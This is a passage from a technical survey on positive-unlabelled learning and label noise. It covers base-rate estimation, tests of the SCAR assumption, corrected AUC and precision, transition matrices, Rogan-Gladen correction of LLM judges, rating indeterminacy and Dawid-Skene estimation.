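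Estimates of the base rate can be poor even on ordinary benchmark data. Bekker and Davis (2018) compared nine methods on data with base rates between about 10% and 76%. The average error ranged from 8 percentage points, for their own method, to 37 points. An error of 8 points may be tolerable when half the cases are positive. Errors might well be smaller for rarer categories, but if the base rate is 0.1%, an error of even a tenth of a point is as large as the base rate itself.

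### When some positives are easier to find

SCAR is most plausible when somebody draws a random sample of positives, which rarely happens. For example, whether a patient gets a diagnosis depends on how severe the symptoms are and whether the patient can afford to see a doctor. A weaker assumption, "selected at random", lets the chance that a positive is labelled depend on its features $x$. This chance is called the propensity, $e(x)$.

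If the propensities are known, for instance because a hospital follows a fixed rule about whom to test, the developer can use them to correct the training data. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) describes how to do this by reweighting the labelled cases. Suppose doctors diagnose a quarter of the sick patients in some group. Each diagnosed patient then represents four sick patients, three of them unlabelled. The developer enters the diagnosed patient as a positive with a weight of 4 and again as a negative with a weight of −3. The negative weight cancels the three unlabelled sick patients, whom the training program would otherwise count as healthy.

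Propensities are usually unknown, and the problem with the base rate then returns for every kind of case. Few poor patients may have a diagnosis because few are ill or because few see a doctor. Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features, and that the developer knows which. If it depends only on income, for example, SCAR holds within each income group. The developer can then estimate a base rate for each group, but only if one of the added assumptions, such as a pure positive region, holds in every group. In practice, their method fits the classifier and the propensities together, so that groups with plenty of information can improve the estimates for the others.

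They tested the method on eight data sets to which they had added up to four artificial features that controlled the labelling, with propensities from 0.2 to 0.8. Its AUCs were significantly better overall than those of two methods that assume SCAR. Treating all the unlabelled cases as negative also beat the SCAR methods on some of the data sets, so a correction based on a false assumption can be worse than none. But they gave the new method a list of the features that controlled the labelling, which a developer would normally have to guess.

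Underestimating a propensity does more damage than overestimating it, because each labelled case is weighted by the inverse of its propensity. If the true propensity is 0.5, the weight should be 2. An estimate of 0.25 raises the weight to 4, while an estimate of 1 lowers it only to 1. The excess weight makes the classifier predict too many positives.

A milder assumption, which may be realistic for many covert categories, is that the more clearly positive a case looks, the more likely it is to be labelled. Bekker and Davis prove that, under this assumption, a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled cases would still rank cases in the right order, given enough data. However, its probabilities would be wrong, and no constant $c$ would correct them.

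Labelling can also depend on something the features do not record. Suppose police identify gang members mainly through informers in one district, and the data do not include where people live. If members in that district behave differently from members elsewhere, the labelled members are unrepresentative, and reweighting by the recorded features may not correct the bias.

### Testing SCAR

PU data alone can never refute SCAR, because they are always consistent with every positive already being labelled, in which case all positives had the same 100% chance of being labelled. A test of SCAR has to rule this out by assuming something about the hidden positives.

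*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test of SCAR that assumes the base rate is known. The researchers train a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled cases. They then take the highest-scoring unlabelled cases, as many as the base rate implies, and treat these and the labelled cases as the full set of positives. They draw 300 random groups from this set to see how much a random selection would differ from the whole. If the labelled group differs more than about 95% of the random groups do, the test rejects SCAR.

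They tried four ways of measuring the difference. Two kept the rate of false rejections within the intended 5% on all seven real data sets. The better of these two always detected a moderate bias in data on forged banknotes, but in photographs it detected the same kind of bias only 41% of the time and a stronger bias 57% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence for SCAR in some kinds of data. When the assumed base rate was too high, the test often rejected SCAR too readily, because its set of positives included many negatives.

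A more basic problem is that the test identifies hidden positives by their resemblance to the labelled ones. Suppose doctors diagnose only patients with visible symptoms, and patients without symptoms look much like healthy people. The test's set of positives would then include few of the symptomless patients and look much like the labelled group, so the test would tend to pass even though SCAR was badly wrong.

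An outside estimate of the base rate allows a simpler check. In the example with frequent travellers, suppose a reliable survey put the base rate at 30%. Under SCAR, 60% of those positives would travel often, and they would make up 18% of the population, but only 12% of the population travels often. Either the survey is wrong or the labelled positives are not representative. A base rate of 15% would have passed this check without showing that SCAR was true.

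### Correcting the performance figures

The same subtraction that makes training possible also gives estimates of performance. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the formulas. Under SCAR, a classifier's sensitivity $s$ is the share of held-out known positives that it flags. Let $q$ be the share that it flags in an unlabelled sample of the population. These flags include correct ones and false alarms, so if $a$ is the false alarm rate,

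$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi)a, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a = \frac{q-\pi s}{1-\pi}.$$

The precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{q}.$$

For the AUC, a developer can measure how often a known positive scores higher than a random unlabelled case. Call this $A_{PU}$. With probability $\pi$ the unlabelled case is itself positive, and the known positive then wins half the time. Otherwise the comparison is with a negative, and the known positive wins with a probability equal to the true AUC. Hence

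$$A_{PU} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{A_{PU}-\pi/2}{1-\pi}.$$

Suppose that a classifier flags half of the known positives and 0.2% of the population. Its performance depends on the base rate as follows:

| Assumed base rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.195% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.150% | 25% |
| 0.4% | 0% | 100% |

In a population of a million, the classifier flags 2,000 people. If the base rate is 0.1%, 500 of them are positives, but if it is 0.01%, only 50 are. The false alarm rate and the AUC are nearly the same in both cases. If $A_{PU}$ were 0.900, the corrected AUC would be 0.900 for either base rate. If SCAR holds, a developer can therefore estimate the AUC and specificity for a rare category quite well without knowing how rare it is, but will have almost no idea of the precision, which is usually what matters most to the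 people the classifier flags.

Any bias in the sensitivity estimate also biases these corrections. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of people with severe depression and 20% of those with mild depression. Severe cases make up 90% of diagnosed patients but only 30% of everyone with depression. The sensitivity measured on diagnosed patients would be 74%, but the true sensitivity would be 38%. Precision is proportional to sensitivity, so the formula would also give a precision nearly twice the true value.

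The corrections sometimes give impossible results, which are useful as warnings. If $A_{PU}$ is 0.9 and the assumed base rate is 30%, for example, the corrected AUC is 1.07. Apart from sampling error, that can happen only if the base rate is wrong or the known positives are unrepresentative. Jain and colleagues note that such values suggest a failed assumption, but in their experiments they replaced any AUC above 1 with 1.

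They also allow for mistakes among the labelled positives. Let $\beta$ be the share of labelled positives that are truly positive, and let $h$ be the share of labelled positives that the classifier flags. This share is no longer the sensitivity, because

$$h = \beta s + (1-\beta)a.$$

Together with the equation for $q$, this gives two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

$$s = \frac{(1-\pi)h-(1-\beta)q}{\beta-\pi}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta q-\pi h}{\beta-\pi}.$$

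The corrected AUC becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{A_{PU}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(\beta-\pi)\right)}{\beta-\pi}.$$

In the example with a base rate of 0.1%, if a fifth of the labelled positives are wrong, the sensitivity rises from 50% to 62% and the precision from 25% to 31%. The classifier looks better because the formula no longer counts it as a miss when someone wrongly labelled positive isn't flagged.

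But the formula assumes that the mistaken positives are a random sample of all negatives. An analyst who wrongly lists someone as a courier probably did so because that person behaves like one. If the classifier flags the wrongly listed people as often as the real couriers, its sensitivity is still 50%, and the correction makes the estimate worse. The later section on noisy labels covers mistakes in both classes, and another covers labelled positives that mostly belong to some other category.

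Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on 12 public data sets with known labels. They hid labels to leave up to 1,000 labelled positives and 10,000 unlabelled cases in each set, and made 0%, 5% or 25% of the positive labels wrong. Uncorrected AUCs were consistently too low. The corrections were usually very accurate with the true $\pi$ and $\beta$, and across all the data sets they were not significantly less accurate with estimated values.

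Some failures were much worse than the averages suggest. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the true AUC was 0.884 and the uncorrected estimate, with clean labels, was 0.842. Correcting with the true base rate of 9.5% cut the error from 0.042 to 0.007. With estimated values, the direct formula had an average error of 0.115, nearly three times the error of making no correction. An estimate of 1, a perfect AUC, would be off by 0.116, so the formula must have given a value close to 1 nearly every time. Estimation programs tend to find the highest base rate that fits, and too high a base rate makes a classifier look better than it is.

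Reporting a range is safer than relying on one estimate. Claesen and colleagues calculate performance at the lowest and highest plausible base rates, and widen the range to allow for the limited number of known positives. They tested this on a classifier of forest types with 1,000 known positives and 39,000 unlabelled cases, about 49% of which were positive. When they allowed for an error of up to 20% in either direction in the assumed base rate, their bounds stayed close to the true curves, though the bounds on precision were less close. In a search for a rare covert category, the highest plausible base rate might be ten times the lowest, and the bounds on precision would then differ by a factor of ten too.

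### Choosing between classifiers

A developer normally trains many versions of a classifier, with different settings, and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. Wang and colleagues found that many published PU methods had used validation sets with known negatives for this step. The methods were supposed to work without known negatives, so their published results were better than a real user could expect. Wang and colleagues add that *PU-Bench*, another benchmark from about the same time, also assumed that known negatives were available for validation.

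They propose two substitutes. The first, proxy accuracy, follows from the risk estimator. With $s$ and $q$ as before,

$$\text{accuracy} = 2\pi s + (1-q) - \pi.$$

The final $\pi$ term is the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the highest value of $2\pi s + (1-q)$ is the most accurate. This holds if SCAR is true, the base rate is right, the validation set is large and $q$ comes from a sample that represents the population. In one-sample data, the developer has to put the labelled positives back with the unlabelled cases before calculating $q$.

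An error in the estimated base rate can change which classifier is chosen. Suppose that classifier A flags 80% of known positives and 25% of the population, while classifier B flags 60% and 18%. If the base rate is 10%, A is 81% accurate and B is 84% accurate. If it is 25%, A is 90% accurate and B is 87% accurate. Bekker and Davis describe a criterion that can be calculated without the base rate, $s^2/q$, where $s$ is the share of known positives flagged and $q$ is the share of the population flagged. It equals precision times sensitivity, divided by the base rate, which is the same for both classifiers. A scores 2.56 and B scores 2.0, so A ranks higher whatever the base rate. A may still be the wrong choice for somebody who cares about overall accuracy.

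The second substitute, proxy AUC, is the quantity $A_{PU}$ from the previous section. Under SCAR, it ranks classifiers in the same order as the true AUC, because the correction stretches and shifts all their values equally, so the base rate is not needed to rank them. Claesen and colleagues claim the opposite, and give an example in which raising the assumed base rate from 0 to 10% reverses the order of two models, changing their AUCs from 0.725 and 0.732 to 0.755 and 0.747. The formula of Jain and colleagues would give 0.750 and 0.758, leaving the order unchanged. The reversal probably comes from how Claesen and colleagues place the hidden positives in the ranking.

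Proxy AUC has a different weakness. It ignores the cut-off, so in one of the benchmark's tests it selected versions of a method called P3MIX-E that had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled every photograph positive. Half were positive, so the accuracy was 50%.

Wang and colleagues benchmarked 17 methods on four data sets: two of photographs, one of handwritten digits and one of letters. They defined the positive class in two ways for each data set, which made eight tasks. For each task, they split the data at random three times and tried 10 random settings per split. They then selected versions by proxy accuracy, by proxy AUC and by accuracy on true labels, and tested each selected version on data with true labels. The table shows the test accuracy of five methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first task, the positives are aeroplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. In the second, they are birds,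 cats, dogs, horses and trucks, which have less in common.

| Method | First task, selected by proxy accuracy | First task, selected by true labels | Second task, selected by proxy accuracy | Second task, selected by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dist-PU, adjusted | 87.1% | 88.5% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| PUSB, adjusted | 86.2% | 86.5% | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| Basic risk estimator, adjusted | 85.9% | 86.5% | 77.2% | 79.0% |
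| CVIR | 85.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2% | 81.8% | 55.6% | 71.2% |

"Adjusted" means that the labelled positives were returned to the unlabelled cases. No method was best on every task. Dist-PU had the best accuracy on the first task but was well behind the leaders on the second, even though both tasks used the same photographs. The basic risk estimator, from 2015, came within about two points of the best method on both tasks.

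Selecting by proxy accuracy worked well for most methods. On the first task, all but one lost less than three points compared with selection by true labels. The exception, Holistic-PU, fell from 82% to the level of guessing. If a researcher had tuned it on true labels, the reported accuracy would have misled users who don't have them.

These tests favoured the substitutes in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues made the PU data by hiding labels at random, so SCAR was true by construction. Second, about half of the cases in the photograph tasks were positive. In a search for a rare category, proxy accuracy would be nearly useless even with the right base rate. If 0.1% of people are positive, a classifier that flags nobody is 99.9% accurate. The classifier in the earlier example, which finds half of the positives and flags 0.2% of the population, is 99.8% accurate, so selecting by proxy accuracy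 would mean choosing the one that flags nobody.

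## Wrong labels, and disagreement that is not error

Most PU methods treat the positive labels as correct and every other case as unknown. In many data sets, however, every case has a label, and some of the positive and negative labels are wrong. A clinic's records may list some healthy people as depressed and some depressed people as healthy. Such differences between recorded and true labels are called label noise. A developer who knows how often each kind of mistake occurs can correct for it, but these rates are hard to estimate without true labels.

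### Uniform, class-dependent and case-dependent noise

In the simplest model, called uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, as if a careless typist had flipped a few at random. In class-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake depends on the true label. A transition matrix lists these chances. The proxy in the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, has this one:

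| True label | Chance of a positive label | Chance of a negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Negative | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In case-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake also depends on the features of the case, so each kind of case has its own matrix. For example, a radiologist is more likely to mislabel a blurry X-ray than a clear one (*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, 2026).

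As before, let $s$ be the sensitivity and $a$ the false alarm rate, but now of the labels themselves. If the noise is class-dependent, a case with features $x$ has the following chance of a positive label:

$$P(\text{labelled positive} \mid x) = a + (s-a)\,P(\text{positive} \mid x).$$

As long as $s$ is larger than $a$, this rises with the true probability, so a classifier trained on the noisy labels will still rank cases in the right order, given enough data. But the cut-off may be wrong. With the proxy above, a case is more likely than not to be labelled positive only if its chance of being truly positive is over 60%, so a classifier that predicts the more likely label will classify cases whose chance is between 50% and 60% as negative. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that uniform noise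 does not move the cut-off.

Case-dependent noise can also change the ranking of patients. Suppose radiologists recognise 90% of sick patients from clear X-rays but only 40% from blurry ones, and never label a healthy patient as sick. A patient with a blurry X-ray and an 80% chance of disease has a 32% chance of a positive label. A patient with a clear X-ray and a 50% chance of disease has a 45% chance of a positive label, and so ranks higher.

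### Correcting with known error rates

There are two ways to use a known matrix in training. In the first, the classifier estimates the probability of the true label, and the training program uses the matrix to convert this into a probability for the recorded label before comparing the two. The second way changes the penalties. Let $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ be the penalties that a classifier would incur on a case if its true label were positive or negative. We want penalties $L_+$ and $L_-$ for the recorded labels that come out right on average:

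$$s L_+ + (1-s)L_- = \ell_+, \qquad a L_+ + (1-a)L_- = \ell_-.$$

The solution is

$$L_+ = \frac{(1-a)\ell_+ - (1-s)\ell_-}{s-a}, \qquad L_- = \frac{s\,\ell_- - a\,\ell_+}{s-a}.$$

With the proxy above, each case labelled positive enters the training data twice, as a positive with weight 1.27 and as a negative with weight −0.27. The negative weight cancels the effect of mistaken labels, much as it did for undiagnosed patients in PU learning.

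Error rates can also correct an estimate of the base rate $\pi$. The previous section used the equation $q = \pi s + (1-\pi)a$ to find the false alarm rate from a known base rate. If $q$ is now the share of the population that has a positive label, the same equation gives the base rate from known error rates:

$$\pi = \frac{q-a}{s-a}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the first section's example, the proxy marked 6.5% of people. The formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, which is the true base rate.

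When the category is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. If the developer assumed a rate of 4%, the estimate would be 3.3%. At 6% it would be 0.7%, and at 7% it would be negative.

Researchers now use the formula to correct LLM judges, which are language models that rate the outputs of other systems. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts half of a system's answers, only a third of the full set are correct, and if it accepts 30%, none are. The researchers estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of answers. When the judge accepts 30%, they need about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

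*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports how accurately GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs of comments with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of the other 94 similar. If it called 10% of new pairs similar, correcting for these error rates would give an estimate of 8.1%. But with only three false alarms, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, and that uncertainty alone would let the corrected estimate range from about 1% to 11%.

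*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimator becomes unstable when $s-a$ is small, because any error in $q$ is divided by that difference. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with automated sales agents. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations, the true share could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact error rates. On one data set the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the number of defects.

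The Rogan-Gladen estimator allows the base rate to differ between the human-labelled sample and the new data. Lee and colleagues show that such a difference biases some rival methods. But the estimator requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both, and they may differ if the new cases are harder.

### Error rates without true labels

In all these examples, people had labelled some cases in a way the researchers trusted. Noisy labels alone do not determine the error rates. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example with three classes, in which a case has a 25% chance of getting the first label, 45% the second and 30% the third. Two different transition matrices fit these figures perfectly, but one implies that the true chances are 18%, 59% and 23%, and the other implies 13%, 70% and 17%. Labels with no errors would fit too,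 as in the first section's example.

One way to choose between explanations is to find anchor points, cases whose features make their true class certain. If everyone in a group is certain to be positive and 80% of them have positive labels, the labels' sensitivity is 80%. A group of certain negatives gives the false alarm rate in the same way. The positive anchors are like the web pages with a "buy" button in the previous section.

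Anchors must be identified before they can be used. Some programs pick them from the noisy data, typically by choosing the cases most likely to have a positive label, but this assumes that anchors exist. Suppose the purest group in the 2% example contains only 80% true positives. The proxy will mark 65% of that group as positive, so the program will estimate a sensitivity of 0.65 instead of 0.80 and a base rate of 2.5%. Neural networks add another error because they tend to give overconfident probabilities when trained on noisy labels.

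Zhang and colleagues avoid searching for anchors, but their method still assumes that some exist. It selects the explanation that fits the data and makes the true classes easiest to tell apart, which attributes as much uncertainty as possible to the labels. If couriers and travelling traders do have similar phone records, the method will treat the overlap as labelling mistakes.

Anchors can mislead even when the developer identifies them correctly, because they are the easiest cases. Analysts might recognise 95% of couriers who behave exactly like couriers but only half of the careful ones. The error rates at the anchors would then make the labels look much more accurate than they are.

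The other main approach is to collect several labels for each case. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Instant*, restate a theorem by Liu and colleagues that three "informative" noisy labels per case are both sufficient and necessary to identify the transition matrix. To see why two may not be enough, suppose that several readers with the same error rates label every case separately. Two explanations can agree completely about what two readers will do:

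| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of each reader | 80% | 57% |
| False alarm rate of each reader | 10% | 0% |
| Cases that both of two readers mark | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Cases that exactly one of two readers marks | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Cases that all of three readers mark | 10.3% | 7.7% |

With a third reader, the developer can tell them apart. This requires the readers' mistakes to be independent among cases with the same true label. It also requires many cases with three labels each and, if the noise depends on the case, many such cases of every kind. The next section examines the independence assumption and methods for estimating each reader's accuracy.

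A label is informative in this sense if its transition matrix has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. With two classes, the sensitivity only has to differ from the false alarm rate. Even a reader who is usually wrong can meet this condition, so the developer also has to assume that readers do better than chance. Otherwise, the same data would fit equally well with positive and negative swapped. Full rank is harder to achieve with more classes. For example, if an analyst sorts people into members, supporters and outsiders, but true members and true supporters get each label at the same rates, the label isn't informative, even if the analyst never makes a mistake about outsiders.

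Nguyen and colleagues object that full rank gets harder to ensure as the number of classes grows, and that nobody has explained what an annotator must be like to satisfy the condition. In their own result, identification requires $2C-1$ labels per case for $C$ classes. That is three labels for two classes, as in the earlier theorem, but five for three classes and 1,999 for a thousand.

The two results are compatible. Three labels are enough when the matrix has full rank, while $2C-1$ labels also guarantee identification for matrices of lower rank. The objection is fair, since a developer without true labels can hardly check the rank of a large matrix beforehand. But even $2C-1$ labels must be informative. If analysts treat members and supporters identically, no number of labels will separate them.

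Collecting 1,999 labels per case is impractical, so Nguyen and colleagues generate extra ones from the labels of similar cases. This did well on several benchmarks, but it would do badly if annotators made the same mistake on all the similar cases, because the generated labels would repeat it. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses a case's labels for other categories in place of labels from extra readers. Those labels must also be independent of each other among cases with the same true label.

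### Labels that follow a rule

Intelligence analysts often use a common rule to decide who counts as a member of a group, and this tends to produce case-dependent noise. Suppose they count anyone who has phoned a known member at least twice. In a town of 1,000 people, 100 are members, of whom 60 have made such calls and 40 avoid the phone. Of the 900 others, 45 have also made such calls, mostly because they are relatives of members. Applying the rule again would repeat the same errors, because it marks every relative who calls twice and misses every member who avoids the phone. The errors therefore depend on the case, even though the labels' sensitivity of 0.60 and false alarm rate of 5% look like class-dependent noise.

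The Rogan-Gladen formula would still work in this town if somebody knew the two error rates. The analysts mark 105 people, and (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) gives the true base rate of 10%. In another town, where only 30% of members make such calls, the formula with the same error rates would give 4.5%, although the true rate is still 10%.

A corrected training program would do worse. The labels are positive for everyone who made the calls and negative for everyone else. A program that looks for anchors in the data would therefore estimate the sensitivity at 100% and the false alarm rate at zero. It would correct nothing, although 45 of the 105 people labeled positive are not members.

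Asking three analysts doesn't help if they all follow the rule, because they will all give the same label. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* assumes that the chances of the two kinds of mistake add up to less than 1 for every kind of case. That assumption fails for the frequent callers in this town. The rule marks all of them as members, so its chance of missing a member is 0 and its chance of wrongly marking a non-member is 1. Once we know that someone is a frequent caller, we learn nothing more from the label about whether they are a member.

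An outside estimate of the sensitivity could reveal the problem. Under class-dependent noise, the share of positive labels in any group must lie between the false alarm rate and the sensitivity, here 5% and 60%. A large group in which everyone has a positive label would therefore show that the noise is not class-dependent. Without the outside estimate, the same group would look like a set of anchors.

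Real analysts also use judgement, so their errors are less regular than this, but most of their errors are still on cases that look misleading. Li and colleagues note that labels produced by a classifier have the same problem, since classifiers are more likely to be wrong about hard cases. In tests on medical images, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods based on transition matrices did much worse with case-dependent noise than with uniform noise. By contrast, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) says that methods assuming class-dependent noise have worked in practice even where the noise may vary between cases. That may be true of many data sets, but researchers can only find out which ones by comparing the results with true labels.

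*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states that case-dependent noise is not identifiable in general. Other researchers have added assumptions, such as an upper limit on the error rates, but Yao and colleagues say that these are hard to verify from noisy data alone. They propose using the structure of the features instead. For example, the digit in a photograph of a house number determines much of how the photograph looks, so photographs of the same digit form clusters. The clusters don't show which digit is which, so the method also relies on labels it selects as reliable. With phone records, the clearest clusters might well correspond to occupations rather than to membership.

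### When more than one label is defensible

All these corrections assume that each case has one right label. Lee and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume human raters agree or a fixed procedure has already resolved any disagreement. But careful raters sometimes disagree without any of them making a mistake, as with the remark "You're being ridiculous" in the first section.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how rating indeterminacy affects tests of LLM judges. Under rating indeterminacy, a rater may consider several ratings of an item correct because the criteria allow more than one reasonable interpretation. An earlier paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, attributes such indeterminacy to ambiguity, where the item lacks context, and to vagueness, where a concept such as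 "stereotype" is poorly defined.

Developers usually test a judge by asking several people to choose one rating for each item, taking the most popular choice as the right answer, and measuring how often the judge agrees. Guerdan and colleagues call the instruction to choose one rating "forced choice". The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every rating that the person considers reasonable. Their model connects the two with the equation

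$$O = F(E\,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ gives the share of raters who would endorse each response set if they thought carefully, $E$ describes slips of attention, and $F$ describes how raters choose when they find several ratings reasonable. Developers usually see only $O$, the raters' final choices. The researchers prove that, even if nobody makes a slip, $O$ does not determine $\theta$ unless the available options cover every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding an option such as "maybe" for raters who find both answers reasonable.

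Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Forty think it clearly is, 40 think it clearly isn't, and 20 find both answers reasonable. If those 20 all choose "not toxic", the comment gets only 40 votes for "toxic", although 60 people would accept that label. Now suppose an LLM judge's assessments split the same way, but it answers "toxic" whenever it rates both answers as reasonable. Its most common answer will be "toxic", and the test will count this as a mistake, even though a judge whose assessments lean further towards "not toxic" than the raters' could pass.

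In their final experiments, with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, standard validation sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported 34%, based on five models and one collection of online comments. People had rated the comments by forced choice, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each judge would make the same decision as the raters about whether to suppress a comment:

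| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Standard validation selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 whatever the assumed share, because it uses only the forced choices. At 30%, that choice loses 0.29 out of 0.84, or about 34%. The researchers asked the models for both kinds of answer to see whether 30% was plausible, but nobody had asked the human raters for both. The models' shares were 32% and 44% for these two, and between 4% and 11% for the other three.

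Mistral Small's improvement is less impressive than it looks. A higher assumed share can only add comments to the toxic group, so if the model's decisions stayed the same, it must have called at least 94% of the comments toxic for its agreement to rise from 6% to 100%. A program that called every comment toxic would have done about as well at an assumed share of 40%. The experiment does show that the best judge depends on what counts as toxic, which the forced-choice ratings do not determine.

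The researchers also simulated raters and judges, so they knew the true distribution of opinion. Random slips by human raters had less effect on which judge won than differences in how people and judges chose between reasonable answers. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than anything else they varied. When the options covered every response set, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings did when the options did not.

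### Disagreement and decisions

A program that treats all disagreement as noise can discard real differences of opinion. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% do not, the program may label the comment toxic and assign high error rates to the 40%. If some of those raters belong to a group that uses a word in the comment differently, the program will learn to ignore that group. Keeping the whole distribution of ratings avoids this and shows developers which comments are borderline.

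A decision still needs a single answer. A website has to publish a comment or suppress it, and a court has to release a defendant or detain them. Guerdan and colleagues turn the distribution into a decision with a cut-off, such as suppressing any comment that at least half of raters would call toxic, and say that choosing the cut-off is a matter of policy. This is better than taking a majority vote at the start, because a website can later change the cut-off to a quarter without collecting new ratings. However, it requires enough ratings per item. In the simulations, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items.

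The choice of cut-off also affects estimates of how common something is. In the toxicity data, the estimated share of toxic comments at a cut-off of one half doubled if 5% of the people who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot correct for this, because a judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate depend on which comments count as toxic.

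But not all disagreement should be treated this way. If ten analysts split evenly over whether a man carries messages for al-Qaeda, five of them are wrong about a fact, and recording him as "50% courier" would only describe their ignorance. To find out whether analysts disagree about the facts or about what counts as a courier, an agency could give them an invented case with all the facts supplied, such as a driver who delivered two letters without knowing who had sent them. If they still split, they disagree about the definition, and the agency has to settle it before it can say how often their labels are wrong.

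## Estimating accuracy from agreement among imperfect judges

When several judges disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Over thousands of cases, the pattern of agreement and disagreement can show roughly how often each judge errs. Statisticians have used this idea for decades to estimate accuracy without true labels. The judges can be people, medical tests, classifiers or language models. The basic methods assume conditional independence, meaning that among cases with the same true label, one judge's errors carry no information about another's.

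### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when the patient's true answer is unavailable. Their method starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote. It treats the guess as correct and calculates the base rate and each observer's error rates. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

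The second step gives more weight to judges who seem more accurate. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and the program currently estimates that three judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on positive and negative cases alike. If only the first judge marks a case positive, the odds that it is positive are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or 27 to 28, so the first judge's vote almost cancels the other two.

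Each round of the program fits the votes at least as well as the last. But *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) points out that the program may stop at an explanation that small changes cannot improve, even though a very different one would fit better.

Three labels per case can be enough to identify error rates where two are not. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, managed with two tests by applying both to two populations with different disease rates. In the previous section's example, two readers' labels fitted base rates of 20% and 42% equally well. Suppose the same readers also label a second population, where the true base rate is 40%. Each reader marks 38% of the cases, and both mark 26.2%. Under the 42% explanation, in which the readers never mark a negative by mistake, both would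 mark only 21.5% of the second population, so the observed 26.2% rules it out. As with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the readers' error rates have to be the same in both populations, and they might not be if the second came from a hospital with sicker patients.

Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement have done well in tests. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, scored ten classifiers from a research competition using only the classifiers' own labels. On three of four performance measures, these scores correlated highly with scores based on expert labels. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added logical constraints. For example, nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong. Their estimates came within a few percent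 of the true accuracy on four data sets.

### From covariance to accuracy

Parisi and colleagues use a simple identity that shows where the information about accuracy comes from. Each judge votes +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Judge $i$ has sensitivity $s_i$, false alarm rate $a_i$, and a gap of $g_i = s_i - a_i$. A perfect judge has a gap of 1, and a judge who flips a coin has a gap of 0. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals $(1+g_i)/2$.

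Judge $i$'s average vote is $2s_i - 1$ on true positives and $2a_i - 1$ on true negatives, so the two averages differ by $2g_i$. Under conditional independence, the votes of two judges do not vary together within either class. They vary together only because both judges tend to vote higher on positives than on negatives. With a base rate of $\pi$, their covariance is therefore

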